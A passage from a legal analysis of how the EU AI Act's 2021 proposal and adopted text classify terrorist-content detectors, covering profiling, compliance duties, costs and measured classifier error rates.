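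The added words matter when the police request a search. If they ask a video site to find every upload of an attacker's footage, the site is supporting them in a specific case and so acts on their behalf. That alone does not make its detector high-risk, since one unexpected request does not give a moderation tool a new intended purpose. This argument would be weaker if such requests became routine and the site adapted its software or wrote procedures for them.

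The search would also have to match a listed use. The European Commission excludes keyword searches, similarity searches and searches across images and video from the evaluation of evidence, so a tool intended to find every version of the Christchurch video for the police would not be evaluating evidence. A tool intended to identify the unaltered original for them probably would be, because the Commission counts authenticity checks as evaluation. A tool intended to show the police which uploaders sympathised with the gunman would be profiling.

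### Judging a post and profiling its author

Both the 2021 proposal and the adopted Act take their definition of profiling in police work from the 2016 directive. According to the European Commission, profiling must be automated, use personal data, and aim to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their interests, reliability, behaviour or movements. Evaluation involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about the person, so merely sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

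Nearly every detector meets the first two elements, since it works automatically and a post usually belongs to an identifiable account. Detectors differ in their objective. A hash matcher does not evaluate the person who uploaded a file. A classifier that also analyses the caption still evaluates the post rather than its author, even if the caption reveals the author's opinions. A system that combines someone's posts, contacts and group memberships into a score for extremist sympathies does evaluate the person.

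The difficult cases lie between these, and better detectors are more likely to be among them. Suppose the police give a language model an attack video, its caption and the last hundred posts from the account, and ask whether the video is terrorist content. The model may correctly answer that the account belongs to a local news outlet. Or it may reason that the account holder has praised earlier attacks and is probably praising this one, in which case its judgment of the post depends on an inference about what someone believes.

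Two of the Commission's examples bear on this problem, and they suggest different answers. In the first, customs officers use AI to estimate whether a shipment breaks import rules, partly from information about the businesses involved. The Commission does not regard this as profiling, because the system evaluates goods. By analogy, a detector could use information about an account without profiling anyone, as long as it assessed only the post. The second example is software that looks for money laundering or terrorist financing in patterns of transactions. Such software is usually outside point 6, even if investigators can later link a transaction to someone's profile. But the Commission would treat it as high-risk if it combined the transactions with personal data and assessed people's characteristics.

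The financing example is probably the better guide, because a post, unlike a shipping container, expresses its author's views. On that basis, a police detector could consider whether an account is described as a news organisation without profiling anyone. It would be profiling if it inferred the account holder's beliefs from past behaviour, even if it only output a label on a post. A police force that wants to avoid the high-risk rules therefore has a reason to choose a detector that ignores context, but such a detector is more likely to mistake journalism for propaganda. Platforms have no such incentive under point 6, because it doesn't cover them whether they profile or not.

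#### Tools that flag illegal content

The guidelines give no example of a detector for terrorist content, but several of their examples are similar. The European Commission places software that detects child sexual abuse material online outside the entry on evidence, because its main function is to identify, flag and filter potentially illegal content. The same goes for police software that sorts such material into new images, known images and deepfakes, and for software that flags sex-industry advertisements likely to be linked to human trafficking. None of these tools determines whether evidence is reliable.

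A police content search does much the same with propaganda, so the entry on evidence probably does not cover it either. The analogy is limited because child sexual abuse material is generally illegal whoever posts it, while a video of an attack may be lawful or unlawful depending on the author's purpose. There is therefore more reason for a terrorism detector to draw conclusions about people. The Commission also gives these tools as examples of what falls outside the entry on evidence, and notes that the sorting tool could still be high-risk under another entry, such as the one on potential victims.

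Other examples support the same distinction between things and people. Software that recognises weapons in images is outside point 6. So is a system that rates the terrorist threat to a district from intelligence reports and recent incidents, because it assesses a place and singles out nobody. Police could also measure how much Islamic State propaganda is circulating in each language without profiling anyone, as long as they worked with aggregate data. Using the resulting patterns to pick out individual accounts would be profiling.

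#### Tools that score accounts

The closest example in the European Commission's guidelines is a system that monitors online posts and uses sentiment, posting patterns and networks to classify users, flagging those with a possible extremist affiliation. The Commission treats this as profiling under point 6(e) of the adopted Act, which makes the system high-risk. It would also have been high-risk under point 6(f) of the 2021 text, provided that the police ran it.

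Having a detective check every flag does not change the classification, because the European Commission regards human involvement as irrelevant to whether a use is on the high-risk list. The adopted Act exempts some listed systems, but never those that profile people. Splitting the software into parts does not avoid the classification either. If a police force feeds a content detector's results into a separate program that scores the authors, and the two together influence decisions about individuals, the Commission would assess them as a single system.

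Some police scoring systems may now be banned rather than high-risk. Article 5(1)(d) of the adopted Act bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of their personality. The 2021 proposal had treated much of this as high-risk under point 6(e). In its example about extremist affiliation, the Commission explains why the system is not banned social scoring but does not discuss the ban on predicting crime, probably because identifying an affiliation does not predict that a particular person will commit a crime. A score for how likely someone is to carry out an attack, based only on their posts and contacts, would be much harder to defend. Using the score to support a human assessment of someone police already had factual grounds to suspect would be legally safer.

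### What the entry on crime analytics could have covered

Point 6(g) of the proposal was broader than the other entries and would have provided the best argument for classifying a police content search as high-risk. It covered "crime analytics regarding natural persons" that let the police search large and complex data sets, from different sources or in different formats, for unknown patterns or hidden relationships. Searching data about people could fit this wording even if the software did not evaluate any of them.

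Public posts collected from several platforms are clearly a large data set in different formats. The requirement to look for something unknown is harder to meet. A hash matcher looks for files that someone has already identified. A classifier finds new posts, but they belong to a category its developers defined in advance, so it would be a stretch to call them an unknown pattern. Clustering software that discovered a new propaganda campaign would fit better, as would a tool that linked apparently unrelated accounts because they shared the same videos within minutes of each other. Both might qualify even if they inferred nothing about the account holders' beliefs.

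The entry therefore probably covered some police searches for terrorist networks, but not an ordinary search for terrorist content. The Council of the EU (2021) deleted it in a compromise text later the same year, and it is absent from the adopted Act. The deletion narrowed the Act's coverage. For example, point 6(g) would have covered a system that analyses crime reports, including descriptions of suspects, to find offences that the same person may have committed. The European Commission's 2026 draft places such a system outside the profiling entry.

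The deepfake entry also disappeared, so a police detector that only labels propaganda as AI-generated is probably no longer on the high-risk list. Police software that checks whether photographs or recordings submitted as evidence are genuine is still high-risk, because it evaluates evidence.

### The four test cases under both texts

The next table shows how these rules apply to the four test cases, assuming that none of the detectors identifies people by their faces. A detector that did would be high-risk under the biometrics area.

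| Test case | 2021 proposal | Adopted AI Act, with the 2026 draft guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Platform filter | Not high-risk: a platform is not a law enforcement authority, and the filter judges posts | Not high-risk: the platform acts on its own behalf |
| Requested search | Not high-risk: point 6 does not mention private firms that help the police | Usually not high-risk: the platform acts on behalf of the police, but only searches for content. High-risk if the tool is intended to profile uploaders or test evidence for the police |
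| Police content search | Probably not high-risk, unless it detects deepfakes or looks for hidden links in data about people | Probably not high-risk, unless it profiles authors or evaluates evidence |
| Account scoring by the police | High-risk as profiling, and possibly as risk assessment or crime prediction | High-risk as profiling; banned if it predicts crime solely from profiling |
| Account scoring by a platform | Not high-risk: the platform is not a law enforcement authority | Not high-risk if the platform acts for itself; high-risk if it is intended for work that the police delegate or request |

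In the two rows on account scoring, the same software, with the same data and error rate, could be high-risk when a police force uses it but fall outside point 6 when a social network does. The proposal treats police use differently because the police can put people under surveillance, arrest them and take away their liberty. A platform's score can lead to the same consequences if the platform passes it to the police, which makes reports to the authorities a difficult case.

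### Removal orders from a police body

The police in one member state and a media regulator in another might use the same detector to find propaganda before sending removal orders. The police are a law enforcement authority, but the regulator usually is not. If high-risk status depended only on whether the user is a law enforcement authority, the same software used for the same legal task could be high-risk in one country and not in the other.

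The European Commission avoids part of this problem by looking at an authority's functions rather than its name. An authority with several roles comes under point 6 only when it exercises its law enforcement functions, not when it does purely administrative work. A court could reasonably treat issuing a removal order as either. The order goes to a company rather than a suspect, does not require proof that anyone committed a crime, and can come from a regulator, all of which suggest administration. But its purpose is to prevent terrorist offences, and the definition of a law enforcement authority expressly includes prevention.

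The answer rarely matters for the detector, because finding a post and preparing an order do not involve profiling the post's author. It would matter if the police used the same tool to decide which authors to investigate. They could not then rely on the order being administrative, since the system would also be used for criminal investigations.

The Commission's account of private firms is also ambiguous about removal orders. An order resembles a request for help in a specific case because it concerns a specific item, but it is legally binding, and a firm that meets a legal obligation acts on its own behalf. The service can comply without a detector, but many services will also hash the item and search for other copies. They do this on their own initiative if the order does not require it, but it becomes a requested search if the police ask for the copies as part of an investigation.

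Referrals are easier to classify. Europol's mandate, reproduced by EU Monitor, leaves referred content to the service's "voluntary consideration". A service that checks a referred post against its own rules makes its own decision, so it probably acts for itself even if Europol flagged the post. The mandate also includes helping member states identify people who pose a high security risk. Software that Europol used for this would be much more likely to involve profiling than software that found posts to refer.

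### Reports of imminent threats to life

Article 14(5) of the Terrorist Content Regulation requires hosting services to report imminent threats to life, and a report may have severe consequences for the user. If a filter flags a post and a moderator reads it as a plan for an attack, armed police may arrive at the user's home within hours. The Commission had this kind of harm in mind when it put law enforcement on the list of high-risk uses.

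The Commission's reading still leaves the filter outside point 6. The service reports because the law requires it to, as the accounting firm does when it detects money laundering. The report also results from moderation, not from a search for threats. A moderator, rather than the filter, usually concludes that the danger is real, but that would not take the system off the list if its purpose were listed.

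Suppose the platform builds a separate tool to find potential attackers. It rates every user's likelihood of violence, and staff send the highest scores to the police. The tool profiles users, its only real purpose is to help detect crime, and people may be arrested because of it. Yet if the platform built the tool voluntarily, the rule in paragraph 81 would still treat the platform as acting on its own behalf. That is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of preventing circumvention.

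Point 6 might still apply in two cases. If the police decided at regular meetings what the tool should look for, that could amount to delegation. If officers could log in and query the scores themselves, the police would be using the system, and a provider who had designed it for that could not claim otherwise. Receiving a report is probably not enough, because the officer who reads it does not operate the software. The final guidelines could address this situation by including a test of whether a private tool exists mainly to supply the police with suspects.

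### The contrary reading

Both versions of the law can be read as making this kind of monitoring plainly high-risk. Terrorism is among the most serious crimes, looking for it online is surveillance, and a mistake can lead to an arrest. Both versions give surveillance and arrest as reasons for regulating police AI. The definition of terrorist content depends largely on intention, so a detector that applies it properly has to assess the author. The Commission also gave a system that monitors online posts for extremism as an example of high-risk profiling.

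This reading is right about account scoring by the police, but the conclusion does not extend to all detectors, because the example depends on the system classifying *users*. A recital explains why legislators listed certain uses but does not add new ones, and the European Commission treats the list in Annex III as exhaustive. If every tool that could contribute to an arrest were high-risk, legislators would not have needed to list separate uses in point 6. The Commission also excludes police tools that detect weapons, gunshots and child sexual abuse material, any of which could lead officers to a suspect.

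The argument about intention is stronger. To decide whether a post glorifies an attack or reports it, software must interpret what the author is doing. One answer is that it can interpret a statement without evaluating the person who made it. This holds for most posts, but less well for ambiguous ones, where the best evidence of meaning is what the author has said before. The contrary reading is therefore plausible for a police content search that relies heavily on account histories, but not for a platform filter, which would remain outside point 6 even if a court held that every judgement about glorification was profiling.

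## What high-risk status would require of a terrorist-content detector

Of the four test cases, only account scoring by the police was clearly high-risk under the 2021 proposal. The duties described here would have applied to a platform filter only if legislators had added it to Annex III. Whether they should have added it depends partly on how well the duties suit a filter, and some suit it badly.

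The 2021 proposal sets requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 and makes the provider responsible for meeting them. Article 29 gives users a shorter list of duties. The adopted AI Act keeps this division but softens several requirements.

### Risk management and accuracy

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, reduce them as far as possible through design, and test the system before launch against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider must tell users about it.

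A detector can miss propaganda or remove lawful posts, and reducing one risk usually increases the other. Article 9 does not specify how to weigh these errors, so the provider decides which balance is acceptable. A platform usually has more to lose from leaving an attack video up than from removing a news report, so it would probably accept many wrongful removals.

The provider would also have to plan for misuse, such as a customer using a terrorism classifier on a protest movement's posts. Article 9(8) would require the provider to consider children specifically, which matters for any platform that teenagers use.

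Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. The choice of measure matters a great deal because terrorist content is rare. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, 1,000 of which are terrorist content, and its classifier catches 95% of these but wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless posts. The classifier labels about 99.9% of all posts correctly, yet fewer than one in eleven of its roughly 10,950 daily flags is correct. A tool that flagged nothing would label 99.99% of posts correctly. An accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the provider also reports what share of terrorist content the detector finds and what share of its flags are correct.

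The proposal leaves that choice to the provider, although Article 13 requires the instructions to describe performance for the groups on which the system is meant to be used. For a filter, that could mean reporting separate error rates for speakers of different languages. The adopted Act requires the Commission to encourage common benchmarks.

Article 15 would also require a detector to have reasonable protection against deliberate attacks, including altered copies of known videos and attempts to corrupt its training data or hash database. The same article addresses feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased output. Macdonald and colleagues describe how Facebook's algorithms analyse posts the company has already removed for promoting terrorism to improve later performance. If some of those removals were wrong and nobody corrected them, the classifier would learn to repeat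 the mistakes.

### Training and test data

Article 10 of the proposal requires training, validation and test data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No collection of terrorist content could literally meet that standard. Some labels will always be open to dispute because people disagree about whether a post glorifies an attack, and no dataset can include posts that extremists have yet to write. The adopted Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors.

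Even the softer version would be hard to meet. A detector for the whole EU has to work in 24 official languages and in others that residents speak, such as Arabic, Turkish and Kurdish. It also has to recognise jihadist, far-right and other terrorist material. Some combinations of language and ideology will have very few examples. A provider might find thousands of Islamic State posts in Arabic and almost no far-right incitement in Maltese. Generative AI can fill some of the gaps with artificial examples, as Macdonald and colleagues suggest. But a test on artificial examples measures how well the detector recognises another model's imitations of propaganda, which may differ from real propaganda.

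The lack of good data has had serious effects. According to leaked documents cited by Macdonald and colleagues, 77% of the Arabic-language content that Facebook removed for promoting terrorism was removed wrongly. Testing in the relevant dialects would probably have revealed much of the problem before launch. But company insiders already knew that coverage of many languages was inadequate, so a duty to gather information might have changed little without a penalty.

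#### Lawful access to terrorist material

A provider needs real terrorist content to train and test a detector, but Article 10 does not give it a right to obtain any. Large platforms can reuse content they have removed. Macdonald and colleagues report that smaller vendors have more difficulty because no public datasets exist and data protection law restricts sharing. The content often reveals people's religious or political beliefs, and EU law protects such data especially strictly.

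The Terrorist Content Regulation requires services to keep removed content for six months, but only for appeals and for work against terrorist offences. A platform could argue that training a detector helps to prevent such offences, but the argument is weaker for a vendor that wants to sell the detector. Six months is also a short time to keep a test set for comparing this year's classifier with last year's. The AI Act proposal contains no exemption from national criminal law, so a vendor would have to check in each country whether its staff could lawfully hold weapons instructions or attack footage to train or test a detector.

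Article 10(5) of the 2021 proposal would help a little. It allows providers to process sensitive personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, for example to check whether a classifier flags religious Muslims more often than other users. It does not cover ordinary training. The 2026 amendment put a provision on bias detection among the Act's general rules as Article 4a, and Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text.

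Article 54 offers a second way, through regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments supervised by public authorities. Developers could reuse personal data there to build tools for preventing crime, under the control of the competent authorities. They would have to delete the data when they left the sandbox. This fits poorly with Article 64, which gives inspectors full access to a provider's training and test data, because the data might already be deleted when inspectors ask for it.

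### Documentation, logs and the risk of evasion

Before launch, the provider must prepare technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements. For a detector, this would include where the examples came from, who labelled them, how the provider chose the cut-off scores, and the test results. Article 12 also requires the system to record events automatically, but the proposal specifies the minimum contents of these logs only for biometric identification. A useful log for a detector would record the model version, the score, the action taken and any later reversal, so that an investigator could work out why a post was removed.

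A detector's logs would also list people whose posts it had linked to terrorism. The proposal says providers and users should keep logs for an "appropriate" period, and the adopted Act sets a general minimum of six months. A provider that kept them much longer to study errors would hold sensitive data about many people who had done nothing wrong.

Extremists could use a detector's detailed documentation to evade it, but most of that documentation would not be public. The technical file goes to the authorities, who must keep trade secrets and source code confidential. If a police force develops the system itself, the file stays on police premises under Article 70, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it.

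The instructions for use are a greater problem. Article 13 requires them to state known circumstances that reduce accuracy, and Annex VIII of the proposal has the provider submit them to a public EU database. Police systems are exempt from that publication rule, but a platform filter added to Annex III outside the law enforcement area would not have been unless legislators changed the rule. Its provider might have had to publish that the filter performed badly on mirrored video or on audio in a certain dialect, which propagandists could use to evade it.

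A reasonable solution would be to publish error rates by language but disclose technical weaknesses only to inspectors and customers. Error rates would help evaders somewhat, but users need this information to judge whether a filter treats them fairly. Propagandists can also learn a lot by uploading altered files and seeing which ones stay online, so secrecy protects a filter less than it might seem.

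### Human oversight and the one-hour deadline

Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, avoid trusting it too readily, reverse its decisions and stop it. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every removal. The proposal requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. The adopted Act allows exceptions to this requirement for the police and border authorities.

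A platform could therefore let its filter remove posts automatically and still comply, as long as staff monitored the results and could restore posts. It is unclear how much checking is enough. In the example above, reviewing one day's flags would take about 61 hours at 20 seconds per flag, or about 915 hours (114 eight-hour shifts) at five minutes per flag. A platform could afford the 20-second reviews, but moderators working at that speed are likely to approve whatever the filter suggests.

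The one-hour deadline applies to removal orders, which cover items an authority has already assessed, and this reduces its conflict with human oversight. Oversight becomes harder when a service uses its detector to look for copies, or when an attack produces thousands of uploads at once. The service could remove exact copies automatically and send copies with new captions to moderators, since a new caption may turn propaganda into reporting. It could remove the remaining items first and review them afterwards, which Article 14 seems to permit because it expressly includes reversing the system's output. However, restoring a news report three days after an attack would only partly undo the harm of removing it.

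Moderators also need to understand the language of the posts they review. After Facebook wrongly deleted posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque in May 2021, a review found that posts in Arabic might not have reached moderators who understood the dialect, according to Macdonald and colleagues. The 2021 proposal does not specify whom users must assign to oversight. The adopted Act requires them to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For a filter, that competence should include knowledge of the language.

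### Assessment, registration and enforcement

The provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. Article 43 lets providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, in every area of Annex III except biometrics. A platform that built a filter would examine its own documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, attach the CE marking also used on toys and machinery, and register the filter in the EU database. It would have to keep the paperwork for ten years.

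A detector that also identified faces would need to pass a stricter assessment. Its provider could choose self-assessment only if it had applied official technical standards or specifications in full. Otherwise an independent "notified body" would have to assess the system. For police systems, a public supervisor, typically the data protection authority, would do this instead. The European Union's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) keeps much the same arrangement in the adopted Act.

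Self-assessment makes later inspections important. Article 64 lets inspectors examine the datasets and, where necessary, the source code, but there might be too few inspectors. A cost table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* allowed for between one and 25 full-time staff in each member state. They would have had to supervise every kind of high-risk system, from exam-marking software to credit scoring, and few could have specialised in online extremism.

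After launch, the provider must keep collecting data on the detector's performance. It must report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as it establishes a likely link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of them. Serious incidents include events that "directly or indirectly" lead to a death, or might do so. Read literally, this could include a bomb-making guide that the detector missed and an attacker later used.

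Providers must also report malfunctions that breach EU laws protecting fundamental rights. One wrongly deleted post is probably just an ordinary error, but an update that deleted every post mentioning a particular city would be much more likely to qualify. Article 62 applies to systems "placed on the Union market", which means supplied to others. A platform that uses only its own detector puts it into service without placing it on the market, so it could argue that it need not report any incidents. This looks like a drafting oversight, since the duty to monitor performance covers both supplied and in-house systems.

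The 2021 proposal reserved its highest fines for banned practices and for breaches of the data requirements in Article 10. These fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. Other breaches could cost up to €20 million or 4%, and misleading the authorities up to €10 million or 2%. A large platform would have faced a higher maximum fine for poor training data than for systematically ignoring removal orders. The adopted Act dropped the higher fine for data breaches and capped fines for most high-risk duties at €15 million or 3%, with the lower of the two amounts applying to small firms.

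#### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The European Union's AI Act (2024), as adopted, also includes a duty that was not in the proposal. Article 27 requires some users to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, and what they will do if that harm occurs.

The Article 27 duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights falls on public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. A police force that scored accounts for extremism would therefore have to carry out an assessment. A social network probably would not, even if its filter were high-risk, because "public services" suggests services such as schools, hospitals and social housing. Adding platform filters to Annex III would not have imposed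 this duty on platforms, though it is one of the most relevant to free expression, unless legislators had also extended Article 27.

### Who must do what

A large video platform that trains a classifier on its own removed content and runs it on every upload is both provider and user, so it has the duties of both. This makes responsibility clear, but the same company selects the test data, judges the remaining risk acceptable, runs the filter and decides whether a fault is worth reporting.

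If a small forum with two moderators buys a classifier from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the forum is the user. Article 29 requires the forum to follow the instructions, monitor the classifier and stop using it if it appears dangerous. The forum must also ensure that the material it feeds in is relevant to the classifier's purpose.

| Duty | Large platform with its own classifier | Small host with a vendor's classifier |
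|---|---|---|
| Managing risks, data and accuracy | Platform | Vendor |
| Technical documentation | Platform | Vendor |
| Conformity assessment, CE marking and registration | Platform | Vendor |
| Instructions for use | Platform writes them for its own staff | Vendor writes them; host follows them |
| Human oversight | Platform designs and staffs it | Vendor designs the controls; host provides the people |
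| Keeping logs | Platform | Whichever company controls them |
| Monitoring after launch | Platform | Vendor studies performance; host watches for faults |
| Responding to a serious fault | Platform | Host stops using the classifier; vendor corrects or withdraws it |
| Data protection impact assessment, where required | Platform | Host, using the vendor's information |

The small host would benefit considerably from this arrangement. Macdonald and colleagues warn that ready-made tools may be built on data that do not suit the buyer's users, and that outside vendors receive less scrutiny than platforms. Under Article 13, the host would at least learn which languages and groups the vendor had tested. A vendor outside the EU with no importer would need a representative in the EU, so the authorities would have someone to contact.

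But the vendor cannot guarantee good results by itself. The host may choose the cut-off score, and a classifier that works well on public videos may perform badly on a gaming forum where people joke about bombs. The vendor needs the host's corrections to find such problems, and would therefore receive data about the host's users. A contract would have to settle what data they share, since the proposal requires the vendor to collect performance data but does not require the host to supply all of it.

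The division of duties changes if the host alters the tool. Under Article 28, anyone who changes a high-risk system's intended purpose or substantially modifies it becomes its provider in place of the original vendor. If the forum extended its terrorism classifier to detect insults, the vendor's assessment would no longer cover the tool's purpose. A forum that built its own detector on a general-purpose language model would be the provider from the start, and would need documentation about a model it had not trained. The adopted Act partly addresses this problem by requiring companies that supply components or general-purpose models to share information with those who build on them.

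### Updating a detector

Product law is generally written for products that stay the same after assessment, but detectors go out of date quickly and need updating. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after every "substantial modification", meaning a change that affects the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after launch, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

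Adding a new video's hash to a database should not count as a substantial modification, because the software works as before. Replacing the underlying language model probably should, since the old test results may no longer apply. Training a classifier to rate authors as well as posts would change its purpose.

Most updates fall between these. A platform that retrains its classifier every week, for example, could set limits in the original documentation, such as a maximum share of wrong flags in each language, and release only versions that stay within them. The updates would then arguably fall within the exception, although it is unclear whether a system that developers retrain offline and then replace "continues to learn" in the sense of Article 43. The adopted Act's definition of "substantial modification" suits detectors better, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw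 or planned in the initial assessment.

Updates are harder to plan when an attack makes them suddenly necessary. A test set compiled before a new group appears will not include its slogans. A platform might also lower its cut-off score for a few days, knowing that it will remove more lawful posts. Providers could plan this emergency setting in advance and test it on footage from earlier attacks. Article 47 allows temporary authorisation before an assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons of public security, but only if the authority concludes that the system already meets the requirements. Reaching that conclusion would take too long in the first hours after an attack.

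The rule would still prevent some risky practices. Macdonald and colleagues point out that automatic retraining on live data gives people no chance to check an update before it affects users. Requiring providers to test each version against fixed limits would delay updates by hours or days. For most updates that delay seems reasonable, since hashing can block copies of known material in the meantime.

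### What compliance would cost

The Commission estimated in 2021 that the one-off cost of compliance for an average high-risk system would be at most about €14,500. Its cost table also lists rates of €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a quality management system, the set of internal procedures that Article 17 requires. Those rates would matter mainly to providers that needed an outside assessment.

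Critics thought these figures far too low. DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%* reports that the support study the Commission ordered put compliance at 17% of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that the think tank's Ben Mueller had included the cost of setting up a quality management system, which can reach hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that counting this cost would be "misleading" because most AI companies already had such a system.

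CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute, thought the €400,000 figure was too high and objected that the think tank had treated whole sectors as high-risk when the proposal covered only particular uses. CEPS had helped write the support study, so it was partly defending its own work. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted that the Commission had left out some of the study's cost categories and that critics had wrongly treated the two documents as one. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the assumption that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. That assumption affects the total cost to the economy much more than it affects the cost of any one detector.

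The dispute about quality management matters most to small detector vendors. The Commission's assumption is plausible for a large platform, which already has compliance staff and written procedures. A small host that only buys a classifier does not need a quality management system, although the vendor may pass on its costs. A five-person company that sells moderation software is the most likely to face costs close to the critics' figure. Article 17 allows it a system in proportion to its size, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) later simplified documentation for small and medium-sized firms. Neither provision makes it cheaper to obtain and label test data in 24 languages, which is probably the largest expense for a vendor that does the job properly.

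All these estimates were made before a small host could build a working detector in a day by writing a policy for an existing language model to apply. Such a detector costs very little to build, but measuring how often it mistakes journalism for propaganda still requires labelled examples and people who can judge them. Compliance could cost the host many times more than the detector.

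## Whether the harm matches that of the uses already listed

Imposing these duties on platform filters makes sense only if the filters can do about as much harm as the systems already subject to them. Article 7 of the 2021 proposal makes this a legal test for adding a use to Annex III. It would have let the Commission make such additions by delegated act, a measure that the Commission adopts by itself but that Parliament or the Council can veto.

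### The Article 7 test

Article 7(1), which the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) prints alongside Italy's comments, sets two conditions. A new use has to meet both:

1. Providers intend the systems for use in one of the eight areas of Annex III.
2. The systems pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal, in severity and probability, to the risk from systems already on the list.

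For the second condition, Article 7(2) gives the Commission eight things to consider:

- the intended purpose;
- how widely people use such systems, or probably will;
- harm the systems have already caused, or serious concern about it, as shown by reports or documented allegations submitted to national authorities;
- how intense the harm could be and how many people it could affect;
- how far people depend on the outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out;
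- how vulnerable they are in relation to the user, for example through an imbalance of power or knowledge;
- how easily someone can reverse the outcome (effects on health or safety never count as easily reversible);
- how far existing EU law already prevents the risk or offers redress.

The adopted version of *Article 7* keeps both conditions but adds criteria that require the Commission to consider what data a system processes, how autonomously it acts, whether the harm falls disproportionately on a particular group, and how much good the system does. Unequal effects strengthen the case for listing a terrorism filter, while the benefits of removing propaganda weaken it.

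Neither version explains how to combine the criteria. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) found no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines. It argues that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which the regulator first asks how bad the harm would be and considers probability only if it would be bad enough. The more obvious method is to calculate expected risk by multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity and adding up the results. The choice between the two methods matters for platform filters, which make a great many mistakes, most of them minor but some serious.

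It is also unclear which listed use a new system's harm must match. Annex III covers systems as different as those that mark exams and those that assess evidence in murder trials. The European Commission's first annual review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), suggests comparing uses within the same area. The Commission compared cameras that detect traffic offences with the other police uses in point 6, and found the cameras less risky, mainly because administrative offences have milder consequences than crimes. A platform filter belongs to none of the listed areas, so it has no obvious comparison. Credit scoring is probably the best substitute, since it also involves private companies judging very large numbers of their own customers.

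### Evidence that filters remove lawful posts

Much of the recent evidence on terrorist content comes from FRA's 62 interviews in the second half of 2024. Some of the most relevant companies refused to take part. FRA partly made up for this by interviewing outside experts who had worked in moderation, including for major platforms. It does not claim the results are representative. The study is good evidence of how mistakes arise, because people with different interests described the same problems, but it cannot show how often mistakes happen.

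Interviewees thought that classifiers had improved considerably in recent years but that people still trusted them too much. They considered text and speech the most likely to produce false alarms. If a tool relies on the name of a terrorist organisation, for example, it may flag a report on the Taliban's return to power or a discussion of Hezbollah's role in Lebanon. FRA heard that platforms had removed news reports and suspended accounts as a result. Human review does not reliably catch these errors. Some outsourced moderators may pass only a limited number of doubtful cases to specialists, and once they reach that limit, removing a post is the safer choice for them.

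Macdonald and colleagues reached similar conclusions from existing research and press reports, without testing any detectors themselves. Several of their examples are old. Syrian activists campaigned around 2020 against Facebook's removal of accounts and pages that had documented war crimes since 2011. In April 2022 Facebook briefly suspended a Palestinian news agency's page over its coverage of a raid on the Al-Aqsa Mosque. Both cases happened before the Terrorist Content Regulation applied and before current language models were in use, so they show what harm a mistake can do but not how common such mistakes are today. The problem probably persists, though. Experts told FRA in 2024 that takedowns had affected people who document human rights abuses, whose material often does show terrorism and may be needed to prosecute those responsible.

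#### Measurements of classifier error

The best recent measurement concerns hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from all 375 million public tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Three trained native speakers labelled each tweet in the sample. About 0.29% were hateful under Twitter's own policy. The researchers also tested the best available classifier for each language and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a large language model.

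No setting of any classifier found most of the hateful tweets without also flagging a great many harmless ones. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but most of its flags were wrong. The main source of false alarms was abusive language that did not target a protected group. The classifiers also flagged tweets that only quoted hate, which is like flagging a news report about propaganda as propaganda.

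The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets than at making final decisions about them. The highest-scoring 3.2% of tweets contained about half of the hateful ones. On those averages, a moderator reviewing that group would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22. The ranking is useful for deciding what people should look at first, but using it to delete tweets automatically would be disastrous.

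These results apply only partly to terrorist content. Hashing catches known attack footage far more reliably than any text classifier catches hate, and some terrorist propaganda carries logos that make it easy to recognise. But glorification raises much the same problems of tone and quotation as hate speech. Language models newer than GPT-5.1 may also do better. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that some models flagged harmless sentences because of a single mild swear word, and some passed hostile generalisations about immigrants that contained no threatening words. These are selected examples, so they cannot establish an error rate.

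### A worked example

In the earlier example, a platform receives 10 million posts a day, of which 1,000 are terrorist content, and a detector catches 950 of them. The harm to lawful users depends heavily on the false positive rate, the share of lawful posts that the detector wrongly flags.

| False positive rate | Lawful posts flagged per day | Terrorist posts flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
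|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50,000 | 950 | 1.9% |
| 0.03% | about 3,000 | 950 | 24% |
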